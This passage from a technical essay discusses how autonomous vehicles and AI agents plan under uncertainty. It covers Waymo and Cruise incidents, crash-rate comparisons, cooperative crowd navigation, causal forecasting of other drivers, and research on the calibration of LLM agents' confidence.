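California's motor vehicle department then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the new recall, and that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

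A second recall filed the same day did follow a collision. A Waymo car was following an officer's hand signals at a junction when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The public accounts don't include what the car did next, but Rivers describes the general fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the car treated the order as over once the officer was out of sight, it discarded information too soon, the opposite of the Cruise bus crash, where the software relied too long on old information about something hidden. A planner needs different rules for how quickly each kind of information expires, because a hidden vehicle's speed can change within a second, while an order to stop stands until someone cancels it.

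### Pulling over after a collision

When a self-driving car can't continue normally, engineers want it to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping in its lane or at the roadside. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

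Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 from an outside investigation that Cruise had commissioned. A human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---:|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk ahead; the Cruise car is moving at 9 km/h and accelerating |
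| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; the car has reached 22 km/h |
| −2.9 | A car in the next lane hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses track of her, and later detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h, then runs over her |
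| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to wheel slip and begins a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

After a collision, a separate subsystem determined whether the car would pull out of traffic or stay where it was, based on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software misclassified this impact as a side collision and therefore commanded the car to pull over.

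The decision to pull over depended on a prediction that moving the car would hurt nobody, and that prediction relied on the tracking that had just failed. The car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar as she neared the bumper, which Koopman identifies as one reason the software got her position wrong. An error in the map also contributed to the decision to move. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. A fallback is supposed to take over when the main system fails, so inputs that fail at the same time are of little use to it.

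The car paused for a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. Suppose blocking a lane while waiting for them has a loss of 5, and dragging someone has a loss of 1000. Waiting is better if the chance that someone is under the car exceeds 0.5%, and few engineers would put the chance lower than that when the car has just hit something that might be a person. A car that waits can also still pull over a minute later.

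Koopman suspects that earlier complaints about Cruise cars stranded in traffic encouraged the company to make them move quickly. He also objects to the defence that nobody could have foreseen such an event. The software had predicted paths for the pedestrian and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. The Cruise car had also accelerated towards her while she was in its lane, because the software predicted with high confidence that she would be gone in time. She was, but the extra speed left less time to react when she re-entered the lane. Braking at that moment would have avoided the second impact.

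Cruise estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 vehicles in the recall drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision every three and a half months to three years. Cruise developed an update that would have kept the car stationary, but by then California had suspended the company's permits and its driverless fleet was off the road. Koopman thinks this happened more because Cruise failed to tell regulators about the dragging than because of the crash itself.

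### Staying put or moving

Koopman concludes that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. A later case illustrates this sequence. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The child reported minor injuries. Nothing suggests that the child was under the car, so the case doesn't show that waiting prevented a worse outcome.

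Staying put can also be dangerous. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a crash in which another car hit a Waymo on a freeway and left it turned across two lanes. The Waymo then moved forward and to the right twice, trying to get off the freeway, and its front corner touched a sign on a stopped lorry. Scraping a sign is better than staying in a freeway lane if the rest of the traffic is still moving. But on a city street in San Francisco, an autonomous car that also tried to clear the road dragged a woman 6 metres.

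No single fallback can suit every scene, so the choice has to depend on the speed of nearby traffic, what the car has hit, and how much it can still perceive. The fallback therefore has to plan, using worse information than the main planner had. Engineers can make this planning simpler by ranking actions by how easily the car can reverse them. Stopping is usually reversible because the car can start again, whereas it can't undo what it did while moving.

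### When many cars ask for help at once

Remote assistance depends less on the car's own forecast than any other fallback, but it requires someone to be free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo cars stood in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

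Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to park. The paper gives no figures for the requests, the delays or the cars that stopped.

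A simple queue shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose cars send requests at random times to a team that can answer 10 a minute. At 5 requests a minute, the average time from request to answer is 12 seconds. At 9 a minute it is one minute, and at 9.9 it is ten minutes. At 15 a minute the queue grows by 5 cars a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the newest will wait half an hour. A company that sized its team for ordinary days would get almost no warning of such a backlog, because cars normally need help independently of one another, but a power cut makes them all need it at once.

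The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, adds that waiting cars can block other waiting cars, so the order in which assistants answer matters. He suggests that many companies lack good systems for prioritizing requests when there are too many. He also doubts that a car qualifies as level 4, the grade of automation that needs no human fallback, if it pauses in a live lane in a way no human driver would. He wants a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

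The right threshold for asking an assistant for help depends on the length of the queue. Suppose crossing unaided carries a 0.1% chance of a crash with a loss of 1000, for an expected loss of 1, and an assistant would remove that risk. If each second of waiting adds a loss of 0.05, asking is better when an answer takes ten seconds, for a loss of 0.5, but much worse when it takes ten minutes, for a loss of 30. Waymo says it set cautious confirmation rules early in its deployment and is now revising them for a larger fleet.

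Its main remedy was to send the cars information about power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This fits the problem well because the spike in requests had one cause, and operators can send the same information to the whole fleet instead of answering each car separately. But a wrong message would mislead every car that received it, while a person answering requests individually would mislead only one car at a time, as the assistant in Austin did with the school bus.

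Many vehicles in a fleet can also stop at once without requesting human input. The Next Web (2026) reports that a system malfunction in April 2026 left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China.

### Crash rates against human drivers

None of these cases shows whether the cars are dangerous overall. That requires comparing their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. The published comparisons for Waymo come mostly from Waymo. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* repeats the company's claims of 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, claims 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%. Rivers cites the latest figure, 95% fewer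 serious crashes.

Only very large errors in the human benchmark could reverse differences this large. But you can't tell from a percentage alone how precise the estimate is. A 95% reduction could mean 5 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. Chance alone would then leave the true reduction anywhere between about 88% and 98%. If it instead means 1 crash where human drivers would have 20, the range is about 72% to 99.9%.

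Death rates are even harder to compare. By the end of 2025, Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a human rate of one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At an average of 30 mph, human drivers would have about three fatal accidents in 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about a 4% chance of having none over that distance.

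A fair comparison of crashes by Waymo's cars and human drivers has to match the roads and conditions. People drive in all weather and on all roads, while Waymo chooses where and when its cars run and withdraws them from floods and freeways when they do badly there. The comparison also has to allow for minor human crashes that nobody reports, since a robotaxi company must report its own. Outside researchers need to check Waymo's claim that its benchmarks are statistically comparable, because Waymo selects the comparison and benefits from the result.

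Crash rates also leave out most of the events in this section. A car that drives past cones without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes, so the closed-lane incidents would have slightly improved Waymo's rate, even though California's regulator judged that they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". A blocked street doesn't count either unless it causes a crash.

### What a recall can reveal about a planning rule

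A single well-documented failure can refute a universal claim. The Cruise left turn shows that stopping isn't always safe, and the dragging shows the same for pulling over. Incidents can also reveal how a failure happens, such as when a fallback shares its inputs with the system it replaces.

Incident reports can't show that a rule does more harm than good, because they don't include the crashes it prevents. Suppose a braking rule triggers 10,000 times, prevents 30 crashes and causes 3. The public record would contain only the 3, and a regulator who removed the rule because of them would add a net 27 crashes. Recalls also depend on whether a regulator is monitoring the driver. Cruise filed its braking recall because NHTSA asked, while human drivers who brake too hard don't have to file anything.

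A low crash rate doesn't show that a service's planner weighs possible futures correctly, because the rate also depends on the service's maps, routes, remote staff and weather limits. To compare two planning rules, engineers would have to run both in the same scenes. Cruise did something like this when it tested new software against its old crashes, but the old rule had failed in those scenes, so almost any different rule would look better in them. A fair test would also need a random sample of ordinary scenes, and its result would still depend on how the simulated drivers responded to a car that behaved differently from the one in the recording.

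## When the forecast depends on what the agent does

Most planners predict what other people will do and then choose an action, as though the car's action wouldn't affect those people. But drivers often slow down to let a car merge, and pedestrians step aside. A car whose planner ignores these reactions may wait for a gap that never appears, while overestimating them may lead it to pull out in front of someone who won't brake.

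### The freezing robot problem

A robot crossing a busy room has to forecast where each person will walk. Suppose its forecast of a person's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. The 95% range for that person's sideways position is about 1.2 metres wide after one second and 3.5 metres wide after three. By then, the ranges for two people walking towards the robot can cover the full width of a 6-metre hall. The planner finds no safe path, so the robot stops or takes a long detour, although people walk through such crowds every day.

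Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause analysed this freezing robot problem in 2010. They argued that more precise forecasts would help only in fairly thin crowds. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) considers a planner that knows exactly where everyone will walk. It still has to fit its path into the space they leave, and that space shrinks as the crowd grows. If four people approach shoulder to shoulder, even a perfect forecast of their present course shows no way through. In practice they would part to let someone pass, but a forecast that leaves out the robot can't account for that.

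Their remedy was a joint forecast, which treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It starts with a separate forecast for everyone, including the robot, and then reduces the probability of any combination of paths that brings two of them close together. For each pair at each instant, it multiplies the probability by

1 − α · exp(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if both would be in the same spot, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.99 if they are 3h apart. The likeliest combinations are therefore ones in which everybody gives way a little. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path and replans.

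Trautman tested this on video of a crowded doorway in Zurich. In each of ten runs, the planner had the same start and goal as a pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. Its paths averaged 370 pixels long, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a second planner, whose forecasts included no cooperation and which usually went around the outside. This second planner kept further from people on average, but in two runs it passed within 11 pixels of someone, less than a person's shoulder width.

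However, the people in the video had already made room for the real pedestrian, so the test showed that the joint planner could predict an opening but did not show that a crowd would make room for a robot.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested that in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Customers barely noticed their first robot, so they enlarged it to the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They compared several planners and human remote control over 488 runs. They counted a run as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid a collision.

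The planner that expected no cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its runs. The joint planner was unsafe in 28%, and a version that also predicted which food counters people were heading for was unsafe in 19%. These totals exaggerate the difference, because a larger share of the joint planners' runs took place in thin crowds. With the same mix of crowd densities as the first planner, the version that predicted destinations would have been unsafe in about 32% of its runs, still only half the first planner's rate. The first planner also tended to creep along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough, so better steering might have narrowed the gap further.

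Joint forecasting therefore reduced the problem, but the joint planners also failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre. A simpler planner that slowed or stopped until the way was clear had no unsafe runs but could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

### Seeing a merge and making one

To compare possible actions, a planner needs to know how other people would respond to each. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) phrases the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Forecasters usually learn the answer from recordings of human drivers, who chose each action for their own reasons.

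Suppose we have recordings of 100 scenes in which a driver wants to merge in front of another car. In only 50 of them would the other driver make room if someone moved in. The merging drivers can often recognize those 50 from a glance or a slight change of speed that the recordings don't capture. They move in during 27 of those scenes and 3 of the other 50. In the remaining 70 scenes they wait, and nobody makes room.

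| How the forecast treats the plan to merge | What it measures | Chance that the other driver makes room |
|---|---|---:|
| Ignores it | How often drivers made room in all 100 scenes | 27% |
| As an observation | How often they made room when someone merged | 90% |
| As an intervention | How often they would if the car always merged | 50% |

Suppose the loss is 100 if the self-driving car moves in and the other driver does not make room, and 20 if the car waits for another gap. With the 90% forecast, moving in has an expected loss of 10, so the planner chooses it, but the true expected loss of moving in is 50. The planner acts as if moving in makes people yield, when human drivers mostly moved in because they could see that the other driver would yield.

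Let a stand for merging, y for the other driver making room, and θ for whether that driver is willing. The last two forecasts in the table are then

P(y | a) = Σ P(θ | a) · P(y | a, θ)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(θ) · P(y | a, θ)

where each sum runs over both values of θ, and do(a), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the agent carries out a regardless of θ. Among recorded merges, 90% of the other drivers were willing, compared with 50% of drivers overall. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) points out that the two forecasts coincide when the forecaster has the full state and nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome. If the self-driving car could detect the same glances as human drivers, and its training data included them, the problem in this example would disappear.

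The same mistake can affect any model that predicts the consequences of its own actions from records of other people's actions. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls it self-delusion and illustrates it with a game in which a box may hold a prize or a frog. A player who knows where the prize is will choose the right box, but a model that imitates the player by choosing at random learns nothing from its own choice about what the boxes hold.

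Treating a plan as an observation can also make a forecast show other drivers reacting to the plan before they could know about it. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) simulated two cars approaching the same point from 15 metres away. The human-driven car was travelling at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s, but the robot planned to accelerate hard. In the forecast conditioned on that whole plan, the human driver always yielded and the cars never collided. When the robot carried out the plan in simulation, the human driver sometimes didn't yield, and otherwise braked much later than forecast.

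Tang and colleagues found a similar leak in Trajectron++, a forecaster trained on real traffic. They split the car's six-second plan into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. The two later parts, which other drivers could not yet have seen, accounted for about 40% of the improvement. Access to the plan improved one standard accuracy score by 13% with the leak, but by only 5% when the leak was blocked. An ordinary benchmark could therefore favour the forecaster with the leak, although the team did not test how much the leak would affect driving.

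Some forecasters avoid the timing error by simulating the scene step by step, so that other road users respond only to what the car has done so far. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Waymo developed. But step-by-step simulation does not remove the effect of hidden cues. Once the car starts to move sideways, the forecaster can still treat that movement as evidence that the other driver has agreed to make room. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) similarly warns that conditioning a model on an action does not by itself establish how the world would respond to that action.

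### A bus that did not yield

On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving car in Mountain View, California, was preparing to turn right when it detected sandbags around a storm drain. The broadcaster DW, citing Google's filing with the state's motor vehicle department, reported that the lane was wide enough for some cars to turn while others went straight. The car moved back towards the middle of the lane to get around the sandbags and hit the side of a bus. Nobody was injured.

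Google said that its car had detected the bus but predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver also expected the bus to yield. Google accepted some responsibility because there would have been no collision if its car had stayed where it was. It then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield.

Google did not say how the software made its prediction, so the crash may not have involved either of the errors that Tang and colleagues describe. The change should have made the forecast more accurate for buses, but it would not protect the car from a van driver who also refused to yield. The car would still need to keep checking whether the other vehicle was slowing, and stop in time if it wasn't. The Zoox crash in Las Vegas also followed a confident prediction about another driver.

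### Using cooperation without needing it

An autonomous car may have to rely on other drivers' cooperation to merge in dense traffic. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) reports that ordinary forecasts fail in such traffic, and adds a second forecast, of how drivers might respond to the merging car.

Recent closed-loop tests support this, mainly for lane changes. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that starts with five candidate plans, such as keeping its lane or merging early. For each plan, it simulates how surrounding traffic would react, then refines the plan and chooses the best result. The table compares its nuPlan and interPlan scores with those of PDM-Closed and two versions of BIBeR, a 2025 planner that also forecasts reactions. BIBeR-CV first filters candidate plans using constant-velocity forecasts,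 which assume that nobody reacts.

| Planner | Forecast | 1,118 standard scenarios | Hard scenarios | 30 lane changes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PDM-Closed | Constant velocity | 92.1 | 75.2 | 61.6 |
| BIBeR | Reactions | 89.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 |
| BIBeR-CV | Constant velocity, then reactions | 92.8 | 83.0 | 84.5 |
| INTERACT | Reactions | 93.2 | 85.3 | 89.1 |

PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so its low score in the last column is weak evidence about forecasts. A better test is to change only the forecast inside INTERACT. Distelzweig and colleagues did this by withholding the car's plan from the forecaster, and the lane-change score fell by 4.4 points. The car made less progress, but neither version had an at-fault collision. On the hard scenarios, withholding the plan made almost no difference. Forecasting reactions therefore helped the car make progress more than it helped prevent crashes.

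The planner could also exploit reaction forecasts. INTERACT does not make a new forecast each time it refines a plan, so it penalises plans that move too far from the one the forecast assumed. Without that penalty, the refined plans relied on reactions to moves the car no longer planned to make. The car made more progress, but its score for keeping enough time to avoid a collision fell by more than 6 points on both the hard scenarios and the lane changes.

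The opposing view is that a plan should never depend on anyone cooperating. BIBeR's results give this some support, since filtering out plans that looked bad if nobody reacted raised its score by about 3 points in every column. The simulator may also make cooperation look more reliable than it is, because nuPlan's standard reacting cars brake for a car that moves in ahead of them and never speed up to block it.

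*HiCrowd* (2026) reports that learned planners had more collisions when simulated pedestrians replayed recorded movements than when they responded to the robot. In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026), the best planner collided in 12% of runs among 30 simulated pedestrians who never gave way. Varying the training traffic may help. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), training with a mix of reacting and replayed vehicles cut collisions by up to 79.5% in dense scenes, compared with training on recordings alone.

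A car can often invite cooperation without depending on it. In the merging example, it could signal and edge towards the lane, which adds a loss of 2, then move in only if the other driver slowed. If half the drivers make room, the expected loss is 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12, which is lower than for waiting (20) or moving in at once (50). Edging over is also the best choice under the mistaken forecasts of 27% and 90%, so the planner no longer needs an exact estimate of how cooperative people are. This is a form of contingency planning in which the car's first move also affects which outcome occurs.

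This approach works only while the car can still back out. At the end of a short slip road, or when a crowd has closed in behind a robot, there may be no safe way to wait. The agent then has to rely heavily on its forecast of how other people will react, so it may be safest to avoid getting into that position.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Acting on a forecast can make it false. If a car predicts a collision and brakes, the collision doesn't happen. An engineer who counted that as a forecasting error would be training the system to ignore correct warnings.

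Acting on a forecast can also make it true. A car that predicts nobody will let it in may wait at the edge of the lane, so nobody has a reason to let it in. One that predicts a 95% chance that another driver will yield may push in and force that driver to brake. Both forecasts would then pass a calibration check, and a forecaster retrained on the second car's records would learn that pushing in works.

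*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes how an online platform could predict what a user will do and then deliberately steer the user towards that prediction. The platform's forecasts would look more accurate even if it understood its users no better. To check an agent's forecasts fairly, engineers therefore need a record of what the agent did after each one. For a self-driving car, they also need to know how hard another driver had to brake in response.

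## Whether AI agents know their uncertainty and act on it

An AI agent makes predictions constantly, though it seldom writes them down as probabilities. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of old reports. If it runs a command to create a new folder and then moves files there, it is predicting that the command worked. It also has to predict which files the user wants to keep, whether it could undo a deletion, and whether the finished job will be right.

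How an agent should respond to uncertainty depends on the source of that uncertainty. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, reviewed 120 papers and ran their own experiments. In their scheme, the agent asks the user when a request is ambiguous, searches when a fact is missing, and repeats the query or runs an independent check when a tool is unreliable. The agent can't determine which of these it needs from a single confidence score.

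### Measuring an agent's confidence

Researchers mostly judge confidence measures by calibration error and AUROC. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the actual success rate. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An agent that always states its average success rate has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5.

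Token probabilities are the uncertainty signal that takes the least computation to obtain. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability. These probabilities depend on wording as well as meaning. For example, the answers "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. A model can also assign high probabilities to the tokens of a command that is the wrong one to run. Many closed models don't make token probabilities available.

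An agent can also sample several answers and check how far they agree, but a mistake that all the samples share will look like certainty. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case across different models. Three coding models forecast success or failure on 100 programming tasks before any work began. They agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those unanimous forecasts were right. Sampling ten times at each of 50 steps also requires 500 generations, and an agent can't safely repeat a step that sends an email.

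Asking the agent to state a probability takes one extra line of output and works with any model. But the model generates that number the same way it generates any other text, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that training on human ratings can make such numbers more overconfident.

The remaining option is to train a separate estimator on past runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) uses a logistic regression on 48 features of a run, such as how token probabilities vary within a step and how they change between the first step and the last. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the estimator's calibration error was 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the agents' stated confidence. Its AUROC, which measures how well it separates successful runs from failed ones, was only slightly better, at 0.644 compared with 0.614. The agents failed most of these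 questions, so the estimator could remove most of the calibration error just by giving nearly every run a low probability of success.

Such an estimator also needs training runs that resemble the new task. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on simple factual questions, it worked well on another set of factual questions. On graduate-level science questions, however, its calibration error was 0.304, three times that of an estimator trained on those questions. Training on seven varied datasets helped. On GAIA, a test of general assistants that the estimator had never seen, its error was 0.118, against 0.142 for an estimator trained on GAIA itself. The one trained on GAIA still separated successes from failures better.

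### Fifty steps at 98%

Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and any failed step ruins it. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the task is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If all 50 steps instead depend on one assumption that is 98% likely to be true, and nothing else can go wrong, the chance is 98%.

The task's success rate could also be zero. If exactly one step fails in every run, and each of the 50 is equally likely to be the one, every step still succeeds 98% of the time but the task never does. An agent that stated 98% at each step would be perfectly calibrated in all three cases, so we can infer almost nothing about the task's success rate from calibration on single steps. Lin and colleagues prove the same point with two steps that depend on one coin toss.

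The three cases call for different checks. When the steps share one assumption, a single test at the start can remove nearly all the risk, but when errors are independent, the agent has to check as it goes. If it notices and repairs half of its failed steps, each step is effectively 99% reliable and the chance of finishing rises to about 61%.

Lin and colleagues measured how much an agent's steps depend on one another in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from its goal. For one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong steps among those 20. The actual figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. Multiplication was too pessimistic because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

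Multiplying the agent's stated confidences can instead overestimate its chance of finishing a task, because small exaggerations compound. If an agent states 99% confidence in each of 50 independent steps but the true chance of success is 95% per step, multiplying gives a 61% chance of completing them all, while the real chance is about 8%.

The same experiment shows why it matters how soon an agent discovers a mistake. In runs with at least one wrong step, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through on average, and the agent's stated confidence in that action averaged 86%. In 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to a position as close to the goal as before. Only 10% succeeded, because the agent had used up its limit of 50 steps going off course and getting back.

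### Doubt inherited from earlier steps

An agent can be confident about one step even though that step depends on an earlier guess. Suppose it has a 50% chance of choosing either of two configuration files, and once it has chosen, it is certain what to edit. The edit has no uncertainty given the chosen file, but at the start of the task it is as uncertain as the choice of file.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate these two parts. For the second decision y₂ in a task x,

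H(y₂ | x) = H(y₂ | y₁, x) + I(y₂; y₁ | x)

H is entropy, a measure of spread, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the first decision y₁ reveals about the second. In the example, the total is one bit, all of it inherited from the choice of file and none from the edit.

Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require exploring every possible sequence of decisions, so UProp samples ten decisions at each step, follows one of them, and repeats the whole run ten times. It estimates the inherited uncertainty by using simple text matching to measure how much the decision it followed differed from the alternatives. Text matching is a rough guide for computer commands, since deleting "reports_old" and deleting "reports" look similar but have different effects.

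On tasks in a Linux system, UProp's average AUROC over five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven simpler measures. On multi-step questions, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part lowered AUROC by 4 to 7 points on the Linux tasks, so inherited doubt is informative. But the gain over simpler measures is small given that UProp needs about a hundred times as many generations as one ordinary run, and it can't be used on tasks whose steps have lasting effects.

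### Forecasts before, during and after a task

The most direct test is to ask an agent whether it will succeed and then see if it does. Kaddour and colleagues did this with 100 difficult programming tasks. Each model predicted whether an agent built on the same model would succeed, first from the task alone, then at three points during the work, and finally from the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

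| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | Reviewing the patch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The models' confidence fell during the work, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop is weak evidence of growing self-knowledge. A supervisor who stopped every run where confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones. Confidence then rose again when the models saw a complete and plausible patch.

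Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The GPT model simply became less confident overall, by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones. Claude's confidence fell more for bad patches (16 points) than for good ones (8). This may be an improvement in judgement, but with 100 tasks it could be chance.

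Results were more encouraging for research questions, but only at the final step. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that searched the web for hard-to-find answers and stated their confidence after every step. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the final step, but halfway through, neither it nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60.

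The researchers' explanation is that agents keep changing direction. On one set of questions, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs and switched an average of 8.5 times per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search it later drops is a poor guide to the final answer. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than stepping in midway. This is good advice for a search, where a failed attempt wastes only time and money, but it doesn't help if the agent may delete something partway through.

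Final confidence was probably more useful here than in programming because a research agent can find a page that fits every clue in the question, while the patch reviewers could read the code but not run any tests.

An agent's forecasts should also beat a simple baseline. In the ALFWorld runs, Lin and colleagues compared the agents' forecasts with a formula that used only the number of steps taken so far. The formula scored an AUROC of 0.755, against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B's own forecasts, because failing runs take more steps. Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, scored 0.293, meaning it tended to give higher forecasts to runs that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, ranked its runs better than the step count did on a set of shorter questions, but its stated chances of success were about 25 percentage points too high early in a run and higher still near the end. Forecasts in the late steps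 were overconfident for all four combinations of model and task.

Training can improve these forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent with a reward that included the term

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the confidence stated at a step, and Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. Like the squared penalty for driving forecasts with two possible futures, this rewards stating the true probability. In ALFWorld, the agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate.

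Much of the trained agent's apparent ability to predict its own success came from simpler cues. In tests on recorded runs, step number and output length alone predicted success at least as well as the agent's trained confidence in two of three environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of both cues, the confidence still had some predictive value. The agent had mainly learned to recognise, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its confidence is therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person at the start than for deciding when to stop a task in progress.

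### Whether doubt changes decisions

An agent could estimate its chance of success accurately and still fail to act on that estimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering models a series of nine programming contracts. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. With a probability p of success, the expected profit from accepting is 2p − 1 dollars, so a model that maximizes expected profit should accept when p is above 50%. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half.

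The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. If a model puts its chance of success at 70%, its expected profit by that estimate is 40 cents, but if its real chance is 40%, it loses 20 cents on average. Even after seeing their own failures, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. Some still made better decisions. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts and its profits had risen, although its stated confidence had fallen much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even.

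This suggests that better forecasts would improve behaviour, at least when the agent faces an explicit choice with known stakes. Most real tasks don't present such a choice. For example, users don't tell a coding agent how much losing a file would matter, or ask it to accept or decline before each command.

As in the driveway example, the stakes matter as much as the probability. Suppose a question takes 1 unit of the user's time and attention, and the answer would remove the risk. On the same scale, the loss is 0.5 for opening the wrong file and 500 for emailing a confidential report to the wrong person. If the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong in each case, the expected losses are 0.05 and 50, so it should open the file without asking but check the address before sending the email. For the email, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds 0.2%. Lin and colleagues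 argue that an agent should estimate how much an intervention would improve the outcome, instead of asking whenever the risk passes a fixed level.

### A robot that asks for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave the first method with a statistical guarantee for deciding when a language-model planner should ask. They call it KnowNo. Their example is a kitchen robot that a user tells to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works as follows:

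1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
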